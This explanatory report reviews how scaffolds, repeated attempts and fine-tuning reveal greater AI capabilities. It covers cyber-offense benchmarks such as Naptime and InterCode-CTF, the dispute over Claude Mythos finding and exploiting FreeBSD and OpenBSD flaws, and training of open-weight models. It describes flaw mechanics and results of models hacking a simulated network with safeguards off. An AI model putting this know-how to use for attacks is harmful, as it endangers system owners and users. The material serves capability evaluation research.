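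The tasks did not require these limits. Bhatt and colleagues had designed the benchmark to work with any system, so a tester could have connected an agent with tools. Two years earlier, experiments with step-by-step prompting had also shown how much worse a model can perform when it has to answer at once.

### Google's Naptime

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the format made the tasks unrealistically hard, because a human specialist forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises it. They proposed five principles for such tests. The model should have room to reason at length, an interactive environment where it can correct a near miss, and specialised tools such as a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. A program should be able to verify each solution with certainty. The tester should also allow several independent attempts,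 because models were poor at exploring more than one hypothesis in a single run.

Naptime is a scaffold built on these principles. It lets the model look up parts of the source code, run Python, use a debugger, and either submit a solution for checking or give up. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand first repeated Meta's test with the original prompt, which gave them their own baseline. The table shows their scores on the buffer overflow tests, counting only the best attempt at each task.

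| Set-up | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.02 | 0.05 | not tested |
| One plain reply | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Twenty plain replies | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Naptime, ten attempts | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Naptime, twenty attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, most of the gain came from the Naptime scaffold. Twenty plain replies raised its score to 0.20, but every success earned only half a mark, so the model had partly solved about 40 per cent of the tasks and fully solved none. Glazunov and Brand expected plain replies to level off at about 0.50 however many they allowed. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, with fewer calls to the model than the twenty plain replies used. Nine more attempts raised the score to 1.00. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise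 to 0.71 came from reasoning, from feedback or from any one tool, because Naptime provides them all together.

Google's headline figure, an improvement of up to 20 times, compares Meta's score for single replies with a score from many attempts using tools. When both setups allowed twenty attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's score was five times higher with tools.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost no higher with Naptime than it had with repeated replies alone. Smaller models often failed to complete the long chain of tool calls that Naptime requires. They also did worse because the prompt never said that the task was to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but gave no score for it. METR would call this failure spurious, and it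 occurred in a study meant to correct another team's underestimate.

### A flaw in the second test

Google's other headline result was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on tests called Advanced Memory Corruption, in which the model has to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16, not 0.24, in both Meta's test and Google's repetition of it. Part of the rise came from better measurement. Memory errors don't always crash a program, so Glazunov and Brand added a standard checking tool that reliably reveals them. That change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score for a single reply.

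They then found that many of the generated programs contained an unintended shortcut. A routine check stopped the program when it met an unexpected character, and the test counted this as a successful crash. They removed the check and ran everything again. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores before and after the repair.

| Set-up | Original tests | Repaired tests |
|---|---|---|
| One plain reply | 0.16 | 0.12 |
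| One plain reply, with the checking tool | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Twenty plain replies, with the checking tool | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, twenty attempts | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The repair cut GPT-4 Turbo's top score from 0.76 to 0.55, so the shortcut had inflated both the score and the gain. On the repaired tests, Naptime added 0.06 with one attempt and 0.23 with twenty. The scaffold and the extra attempts each helped more when used together, as better prompts and newer weights did for GPT-3. The models may be capable of scoring above 0.55, since doubling the number of steps in each attempt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76 on the original tests.

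Naptime showed that Meta's scores were far too low, but it did not refute Meta's conclusion about cyber attack and defence. Bhatt and colleagues had written that a model able to solve their tests reliably would be a significant breakthrough. GPT-4 Turbo later solved every buffer overflow task, but Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could help much with security researchers' daily work. The test programs are short and always contain a flaw, whereas much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding where to look in a large system.

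Meta acknowledged the result within weeks. In July 2024, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues published *CYBERSECEVAL 3* to support the release of Llama 3 405B, the largest model in its family. They cited Naptime and listed the lack of tools and agent designs among the limitations of their tests, but they again tested exploitation with a bare prompt and left scaffolds to future work. The paper reported that the model beat GPT-4 Turbo on these challenges by more than 20 per cent and that this was not a breakthrough. Since the weights were open, anyone could add the tools that Meta's test had left out. A more recent assessment under Meta's safety framework, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), does include hacking challenges that the model attempts as an agent.

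### School-level hacking challenges

Many hacking tests borrow the format of capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden strings of text called flags. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent built at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, solved 95 per cent of the challenges. Google DeepMind had reported 29 per cent nine months earlier.

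The lower score comes from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 1.0, while the higher one comes from Palisade's agent, which ran on GPT-4o and used o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to plan. A lack of tools probably does not explain the lower score, because *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its model, describes hacking tests in which Gemini 1.0 had a command line and still solved only entry-level challenges.

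Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4 in a simple scaffold, which gives a closer comparison. It solved 40 of 85 tasks (47 per cent) with one attempt at each, and 53 (62 per cent) with ten. In 2023, the team that created InterCode-CTF had reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks. Palisade left out 15 tasks that were broken, needed websites no longer available or required the model to see images, and this could account for the whole rise from 40 to 47 per cent. The smaller set also affects the comparison with EnIGMA, an elaborate scaffold that had solved 72 of the 100 tasks. If Palisade excluded none of those 72, EnIGMA would score 85 per cent on the remaining 85 tasks.

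The largest gain with a fixed model came from GPT-4o. In the simple scaffold, it solved 26 tasks with one attempt and 43 with ten. In Palisade's final design, where it also did the planning, it solved 79 with five attempts. The simple scaffold seems to have suited GPT-4o particularly badly, since the older GPT-4 solved 14 more tasks there with one attempt. A tester who used only that scaffold would have concluded that the newer model was worse at hacking.

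The final design had the model write a thought before each action and make a plan partway through the run. It also kept the full history, whereas the simple scaffold had kept only the last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters. To find out which parts mattered, Turtayev and colleagues changed one part at a time in the version that used o1-preview for planning.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
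|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in place of GPT-4o | 71 |
| No enforced format for replies | 73 |
| 10 turns per attempt instead of 30 | 77 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Planning by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |

Using the smaller model and removing the reply format were the only changes whose effects are hard to attribute to chance. Without the reply format, the model more often wrote commands that the scaffold could not read. Extra turns are not the main reason for the improvement, because the agent still solved 77 tasks with only ten turns per attempt. None of these tests removed the fuller history or the written thoughts, which Turtayev and colleagues considered their most important improvement, so the table cannot show what produced most of the gain.

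The researchers also spent weeks improving the agent on the same tasks they used to score it. For example, they installed software the model had tried to use and designed one version specifically for the tasks still unsolved. As a result, some of the gain may not carry over to other challenges.

Turtayev and colleagues were also concerned about contamination, because an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo had sometimes submitted the flag of an unrelated task. To test for it, they told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right, seven of them in only one or two turns, which the researchers took as a sign that those tasks were easy. In a separate run, an agent working on one task used a website address that belonged to another. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models started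 from a higher score than Gemini. Nine tasks are too few to explain GPT-4o's rise from 43 to 79, and any memorised answers were already in the weights when it scored 43. But the test could detect only memorised flags, and a model might also have read a published solution that it needed a better scaffold to carry out.

Results on harder challenges suggest the same, but the tests compared are less similar. *Cybench* (2024) introduced 40 professional-level tasks and described its own scaffold as far from the best possible. Its agents solved no task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes. The American and British government institutes later solved a 75-minute task with a different scaffold and up to 100 steps. They tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after Cybench's first results, so the newer model may explain some of the difference. Neither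 study's agents solved tasks that take human experts several hours.

### Paying outsiders to find more

For its next experiment, Palisade invited other teams to do the elicitation. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) argue that a single team's assumptions can limit what it finds. They cite Naptime and Palisade's own InterCode-CTF result as evidence, although they wrongly attribute the original 40 per cent to GPT-4o.

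In the first competition, held over 48 hours in March 2025 with a prize pool of $7,500, AI agents and human teams attempted the same 20 challenges. The organisers had set the difficulty expecting Palisade's older agent to solve about half, but it solved 14. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19, and the best agent finished 20th of the 403 registered teams. More than half of those teams solved nothing, so it may be fairer to compare it only with teams that solved at least one challenge, among which it finished in the top 13 per cent.

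Petrov and Volkov take this as support for crowdsourcing, but one of the four agents with 19 solutions was Palisade's own, which was Claude Code with a prompt about hacking contests. Two of the others came from a company called CAI, which had spent about 500 hours developing its agent, and an individual competitor, who had spent 17. Because 19 was close to the maximum, the competition could not show whether the extra work had made CAI's agent better.

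A larger contest the following week gives stronger evidence for having outside teams test models. CAI's agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while the best of Palisade's three solved five. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffolds to do. Had Palisade been the only tester, it would have missed most of what an agent could do. From this contest, Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI agents could solve half of the challenges that take a typical human competitor about an hour. They measured human time from when a player first opened a challenge to when the player submitted the flag, so the times may include breaks and work on other challenges.

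Neither contest is a clean case of a capability jump, because teams could choose their models as well as their scaffolds. The contests measured the best combination of model and scaffold that anyone entered. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI hacking agents, and none accepted, though CAI entered without an invitation. The best private agents may therefore have been missing.

Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, which are prizes for getting the best performance out of existing models, and say the hundreds of hacking contests held each year could host them cheaply. The real cost is higher than the prize money, since the whole pool would have paid CAI only $15 an hour. Bounties suit released models better than unreleased ones, because a developer would be reluctant to give strangers early access to a model without its safeguards. They could still show soon after release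 that a model's capabilities had been underestimated.

### Two weeks of work at AISI

In a more controlled experiment, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold. Its staff changed the command-line tool, the standing instructions and the way the agent handled long tasks. The same model's success rate on AISI's hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points over the previous best scaffold. Each agent made 10 or 15 runs with 2.5 million tokens per run, so chance is a less likely explanation than in METR's experiment, where a better scaffold added 8 points.

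As with software repairs, improving a scaffold that already worked added far less than Naptime had added by letting a model act at all.

AISI's improved scaffold also reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens that a non-optimised scaffold needed. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore do more than seven times as many runs at that success rate.

It is unclear whether AISI measured the gain on the same tasks it had used to improve the scaffold. The main text says the score rose on the "development set", but a caption says the experiments used a separate set of development tasks. If AISI used the same tasks for both, the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

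AISI also compared scaffolds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The best outside scaffolds had their largest advantage over a basic one in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent, but the gap has since narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or designers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

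### Hacking tests in 2026

Most public hacking tests are now too easy to show what a better scaffold would add. A co-founder of Armadin, which tests security with AI agents, claims that its agents beat every public benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Armadin has a commercial reason to say this, but other results are consistent with it. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3 per cent on OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, with twelve attempts at each (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*).

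Human hacking contests have changed as well. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents now reliably solve easy and intermediate challenges in the three main categories they studied. At one event, Insomni'hack, the winning team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file too large for the team's tools, a game on a physical console, and persuading the organisers in person. Before a beginners' contest, the organisers told the researchers that language models were not much help, but an agent the researchers ran afterwards solved 20 of the challenges in under ten minutes.

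Testers have responded with larger and more realistic tasks. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks based on real kinds of software, including web browsers and operating systems. Government evaluators used another new benchmark, ExploitBench, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the tasks, scaffolds and definitions of success all differ.

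Harder tests also leave less opportunity for elicitation. Some testers say in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, and the larger tests have become very expensive to run. AISI's improvement of nearly 10 points took two weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

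The hardest tests can sharply separate new models from old ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their hacking safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at about $50, and notes that nobody was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. No scaffold could raise the Astra models' success rate, which was already 100%. Sol's zero is much less informative, because better scaffolds have raised scores like it before.

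## Whether older models could find the flaws credited to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. Within days, security companies reported that models already on sale could find some of the same flaws. If they were right, restricting Mythos kept less of this ability out of public hands than it seemed to.

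### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up. Mythos first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Copies of the model then worked down the list in Claude Code, one file each. Each copy was given a short prompt asking for a security flaw and could run the program to test its ideas. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

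Two of the flaws became central to the dispute. One was a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the operating system FreeBSD, which accepted up to 400 bytes of a network message into a space with only 96 bytes left. Mythos found this flaw and wrote an exploit that took over the machine, with no human help after the first request. The other flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and subtler. An attacker could send a number so far out of range that OpenBSD's arithmetic overflowed. The system then treated the number as both below one point and above another, higher point, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

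Anthropic also compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could already use, and reported that Mythos was about twice as good at making programs crash and far better at exploiting them. With one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in public software, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos caused 595. Mythos also took full control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 of none. In several hundred attempts to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos 181 times.

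### AISLE's test with isolated code

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reported a test of eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. He gave the models the faulty FreeBSD function, told them that the message length came from the network, and asked for an assessment. Each model had one reply and no tools. All eight found the overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights for each token. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, although the prompt suggested considering what happens when numbers wrap round. Another called the OpenBSD code robust.

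A critic, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times on each version. All 18 runs on the faulty code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported one. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time, so their verdicts did not distinguish the two versions. The explanations were more informative, since the models correctly worked out how little space was left in the faulty code but usually invented a way around the new check in the repaired code.

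### False alarms across a million functions

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised models, measured false-alarm rates of 15 to 46 per cent for frontier models. Suppose a model checks a million software functions, 100 of which have a serious flaw. It catches all 100 but also flags 15 per cent of the sound functions. That produces 149,985 false reports, so only about one report in 1,500 is real. At 15 minutes per report, one person would need about 19 years of full-time work to check them all. Even if the model wrongly flagged only one sound function in 10,000, about half of its reports would be false.

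A second check that discards 99 per cent of the false reports and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones would leave 90 real flaws among about 1,590 reports, or one in 18, which a team could work through. Running the program and watching for memory errors can be an even better check. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports Opus 4.6 had sent to Firefox's developers were real.

AISLE's first test measured whether a model could explain a flaw when shown the function that contained it. Mythos had to search for the flaws, which also requires choosing where to look and not wasting effort on the correct code around them.

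### Tests with whole files

Semgrep, another company that sells code-checking tools, gave five existing models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times with a plain request to find a vulnerability. According to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), no run gave a fully correct account of either flaw. The models did better when they saw only the faulty function, but Semgrep concluded that none reliably identified the right main finding.

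Semgrep's detailed results are more favorable to the older models than its conclusion. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 described part of how the flaw worked in all 16 of their runs on the FreeBSD function alone. For full marks, they also had to give the 400-byte limit or the size of the overflow, and the limit comes from code outside that function. Eight failures on a whole file are also weak evidence that a model cannot find the flaw, since a model with a 25% chance of success on each run would still fail all eight about 10% of the time. Semgrep did not run Mythos in the same set-up, so its test cannot show how much better Mythos would have done.

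A third vendor, Vidoc Security, got much better results from two of the same models. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a method that also starts from the right file, but has the model divide it into chunks. Each chunk goes to a separate agent, which can also read the rest of the project. The table shows how often Opus 4.6 found each flaw.

| What Opus 4.6 received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
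|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 as its main finding | 0 of 8 |
| Faulty function only (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 in part | 1 of 8 in full, 7 in part |
| Whole file, divided by the model (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The change on the OpenBSD flaw, from none of eight to three of three, comes closest in this dispute to showing a clear jump in capability. Some of the change came from extra computation, because the model split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, each with its own agent, and presumably handled the OpenBSD file similarly. Vidoc also graded its own results and did not report how many false alarms the other agents raised. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs but never found the OpenBSD one. Neither model fully identified two other Mythos findings, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that a later agent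 system built on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro found a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos had reported, at a cost of $1.39.

An academic test in May had less favourable results. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos, with no hints and three attempts at each. GPT-5.5, a newer model than those Semgrep had tested, found the intended flaw in five of 18 attempts. Kimi K2 found none, although it had recognised the FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's test and explained much of the OpenBSD one. The third model succeeded once. The paper calls it Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result probably shows little about Opus 4.7. Each stage of an attempt stopped after 20 turns or 15 minutes, which may have lowered all three scores.

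### Cheap models searching a whole kernel

A week after AISLE's first test, Fort reported in *System Over Model* a search that covered every file instead of starting from the right one. It used a simple scanner in which a cheap model summarises each file, looks for flaws and re-examines each suspected flaw over several rounds. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, the scanner went through about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings survived the re-examination. Reviewers checked the 30 or 40 that the scanner rated highest and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in total.

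Three open-weight models took part in both of AISLE's tests of the known FreeBSD flaw. Given only the function, they found the flaw in nine of nine runs and raised false alarms on the repaired version in four of nine. With the scanner and the whole file, they found it in six of nine and raised a false alarm in one. The scanner's repeated checks seem to have removed most of the false alarms but also some real detections. But the second test counted only false alarms about that flaw, and Fort did not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw.

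In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside developer, clearbluejar, then ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both models appeared to miss the flaw at first. When the developer repeated the steps that had failed, Google's Gemma 4 31B spotted the flaw in 17 of 17 scans, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed 11 of 14 reviews. False alarms were the more lasting problem. Only one of the 30 findings from Gemma's first run was real, and it was a different bug. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 findings to five, and it kept the known FreeBSD flaw in five out of five trials. However, judging by the description of the five remaining findings, the step seems to have removed the one real bug among the 30.

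A model that can barely tell a faulty function from its repaired version can still help decide which code to check first. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a model with about four billion weights that scored 0.56 at telling the two apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. They used it to rank suspicious functions that simpler programs had picked out of more than 4,000 projects. Stronger coding agents and people then checked the candidates and confirmed 187 flaws. In a test on publicly known flaws, the ranking put the faulty function in a project's top 25 only 1.4 times as often as a random order did. The programs that chose the candidates and the agents that checked them therefore probably mattered more than the small model.

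### Building exploits

Older models were much further behind at turning a known flaw into an attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Mythos and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, where each task described a known flaw and had a two-hour limit. Mythos built a working exploit for 157 of the 898 flaws and Opus 4.6 for 15. Neither model had to search for the flaws and both worked in Claude Code, so better searching or better tools cannot explain the gap.

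Skilled people could get more out of the older models. *MAD Bugs*, by the security company Calif, reports that Claude built a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw in about eight hours on 29 March, nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Claude started from the public security notice, and a person prompted it along the way. Calif's later *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* reports that Opus 4.6 produced 39 confirmed FreeBSD findings in March, also with some human guidance. Three of these became exploits that gave full control of a machine over the network. Anthropic had put Opus 4.6's success rate at developing exploits on its own near zero, which was a poor guide to what an expert could do with its help.

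### Fort and his critics

The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that AISLE's research should not change anyone's estimate of Mythos, partly because the FreeBSD flaw that AISLE's scanner rediscovered was much simpler than the OpenBSD flaw. Fort replied by pointing to AISLE's record on real software, citing a tracker at the University of California, Berkeley, that ranks AISLE above Anthropic on four of eight measures, including the total number of officially catalogued flaws. He also said that Mythos was not significantly better at finding flaws than much cheaper models.

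He also pointed to curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that a Mythos scan of curl reported five flaws as confirmed, but curl's developers accepted only one, of low severity. AISLE's system later found six more. This is good evidence that Mythos misses flaws that other systems can find. It is much weaker evidence about the small models in AISLE's first test, because AISLE's commercial system draws on a range of models and on months of work on curl. Totals of catalogued flaws also depend on how much each company searched and how quickly developers published repairs. When Anthropic announced Mythos, over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired.

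Other projects had the opposite experience. The maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing software, had fixed everything an OpenAI tool found before Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports in October. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer says that none was a false alarm and gives much of the credit to Anthropic's private scaffold. Neither this case nor the curl case compares two models with the same scaffold and budget.

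In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend on a combined score from benchmarks that mostly test exploits. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because Anthropic had also paid for a lot of extra searching, but it thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms.

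That division fits the evidence better than either side's account. Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 validated, serious flaws by February, according to flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer*, so part of the ability was already public. A system that narrowed the search could use that ability, sometimes with very cheap models. But no older model in these tests found the OpenBSD flaw without starting from the right file, or wrote the FreeBSD exploit without human help.

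## Fine-tuning of open models by others

Most of the gains described so far did not require changing the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further, sometimes with very little computing. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model for 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the number of competition mathematics problems it solved rose from 8 to 15 out of 30. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot prevent such training or take the model back.

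### How people train a model further

The simplest way to fine-tune a model is to train it on example answers. Someone collects questions with good answers, and the model learns to predict each answer token by token, as it did with ordinary text in its original training.

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computer memory. A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, needs much less. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers. The trainer leaves a grid W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A. The model then calculates with W plus their product, BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they hold 131,072, or about 0.8 per cent as many.

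The example replies can come from a stronger model instead of people. In this method, called distillation, the stronger model writes out its reasoning as well as its answers, and the weaker model learns to produce similar text. The reasoning includes examples of planning, checking results and abandoning bad approaches, which bare answers leave out.

Reinforcement learning needs only questions with checkable answers. In a common version called GRPO, training makes the model's better-than-average attempts at each question more likely and the others less likely. Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25, before a rescaling step. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. This is why Ornith (2026), which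 makes a leading family of community models, favours practice tasks that its model solves about one time in five.

The s1 run took about 7 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, or roughly $20 at $3 an hour. Training on all 59,029 questions the team had collected took 394 hours, or about $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of having other models write and grade the examples. Commercial projects use far more data. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* puts the industry norm for training on example answers at about a million prompts. It also says that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics prompts can do better than training on millions of worked examples. However, each prompt takes more computation in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate all the attempts itself.

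### From 1,000 examples to 800,000

Muennighoff and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had a Gemini reasoning model write a solution to each of their questions, which were mostly in mathematics. They then selected 1,000 questions, mainly by discarding those that Qwen could already solve and choosing from the rest across 50 subject areas, with a preference for long solutions.

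The table compares s1 with other models trained from Qwen2.5 models of the same size. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none added | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
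| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with longer reasoning | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's R1 transfer | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Some of the seven-problem gain on AIME from the 1,000 examples could be luck, but the 43-problem gain on MATH500 is much harder to attribute to chance. In the third row, a program inserted the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue and sometimes correct itself. This added two more AIME problems, but the gain came from test-time compute, not fine-tuning.

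The choice of examples seems to matter a lot. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 of their better-quality examples at random, the AIME score was 36.7 per cent. Training on all 59,029 examples gave 53.3 per cent, not clearly better than training on their deliberately selected 1,000. They compared these selections on the same benchmarks they reported, which may slightly inflate the winning set's scores.

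The largest gain came from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek used R1 to write most of a set of 800,000 training examples, then trained several older Qwen and Llama models on them. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored about seven points below R1's 79.8 per cent on AIME. That is 46 points above the first row of the table, but the comparison is inexact because DeepSeek started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, without Alibaba's instruction training. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same base version, the model scored only 47 per cent.

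A better teacher seems to help more than practice alone. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on the same number of examples, but Sky-T1's came from an early Qwen reasoning model and Bespoke-32B's came from R1. Bespoke-32B solved six more AIME problems. This makes it hard to test an open model fully at release, because much better teachers may appear later. The first tests of Qwen2.5, in September 2024, could not have included training on R1's reasoning, which did not exist yet.

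### What Ornith-1.5 was built on

DeepReinforce released its first model, Ornith-1.0, in June 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Ornith-1.0*) and Ornith-1.5 in August. Both are families of open-weight models intended mainly for software work. In training, Ornith-1.5 generates a task, writes a scaffold for it and attempts the task several times. Reinforcement learning then rewards good tasks, scaffolds and solutions.

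Ornith-1.5 continues from Ornith-1.0, which the company says it built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. Ornith reports scores on the same tests for the small Qwen model and both of its own versions, and its other model cards allow the same comparison for larger models. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores in the table come from runs with the Terminus-2 scaffold.

| Size and test | Qwen model | Ornith-1.0 | Ornith-1.5 |
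|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.3 | 43.1 | 46.2 |
| 9 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 53.2 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| 35 billion weights, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 52.5 | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| 35 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| 397 billion weights, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 53.5 | 77.5 | 86.1 |
| 397 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 76.4 | 82.4 | 86.0 |

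The gain appears with more than one scaffold. With Claude Code as the scaffold, the smallest model's Terminal-Bench score rose from 18.9 per cent for Qwen to 40.6 for Ornith-1.0 and 47.0 for Ornith-1.5. The largest model shows similar gains with both scaffolds, according to Ornith.

The right baseline for the middle size is less certain. DeepReinforce named Qwen3.5 as the starting point, but Crucible Labs' *Ornith-1.0-35B-MTP* describes the model as a light retraining of the newer Qwen3.6. It found a median difference of only 2.46 per cent between the two models' weights, and one component was bit-for-bit identical. Mirxa27's *Ornith-1.0-35B-Mirxa27-AEON-BF16* reports a similar finding. Both are notes by people who published modified copies of the model, not formal studies, but identical components are unlikely to arise by chance. The table uses the Qwen3.6 scores published with Ornith-1.0.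 Against that baseline, Ornith-1.0 gained just 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. A comparison with Qwen3.5 would probably have credited DeepReinforce with some of Alibaba's progress.

The cause of the gains is less clear. According to Ornith, version 1.0 involved more training on general text, more training on selected material, and reinforcement learning. The model cards don't list the amount of data or computation used, or scores after each stage, so outsiders can't tell how much the self-generated tasks contributed or whether the amount of further training was modest. The company also adjusted the format of Qwen's prompts for its tests, and it is unclear whether it took equal care with the Qwen baselines.

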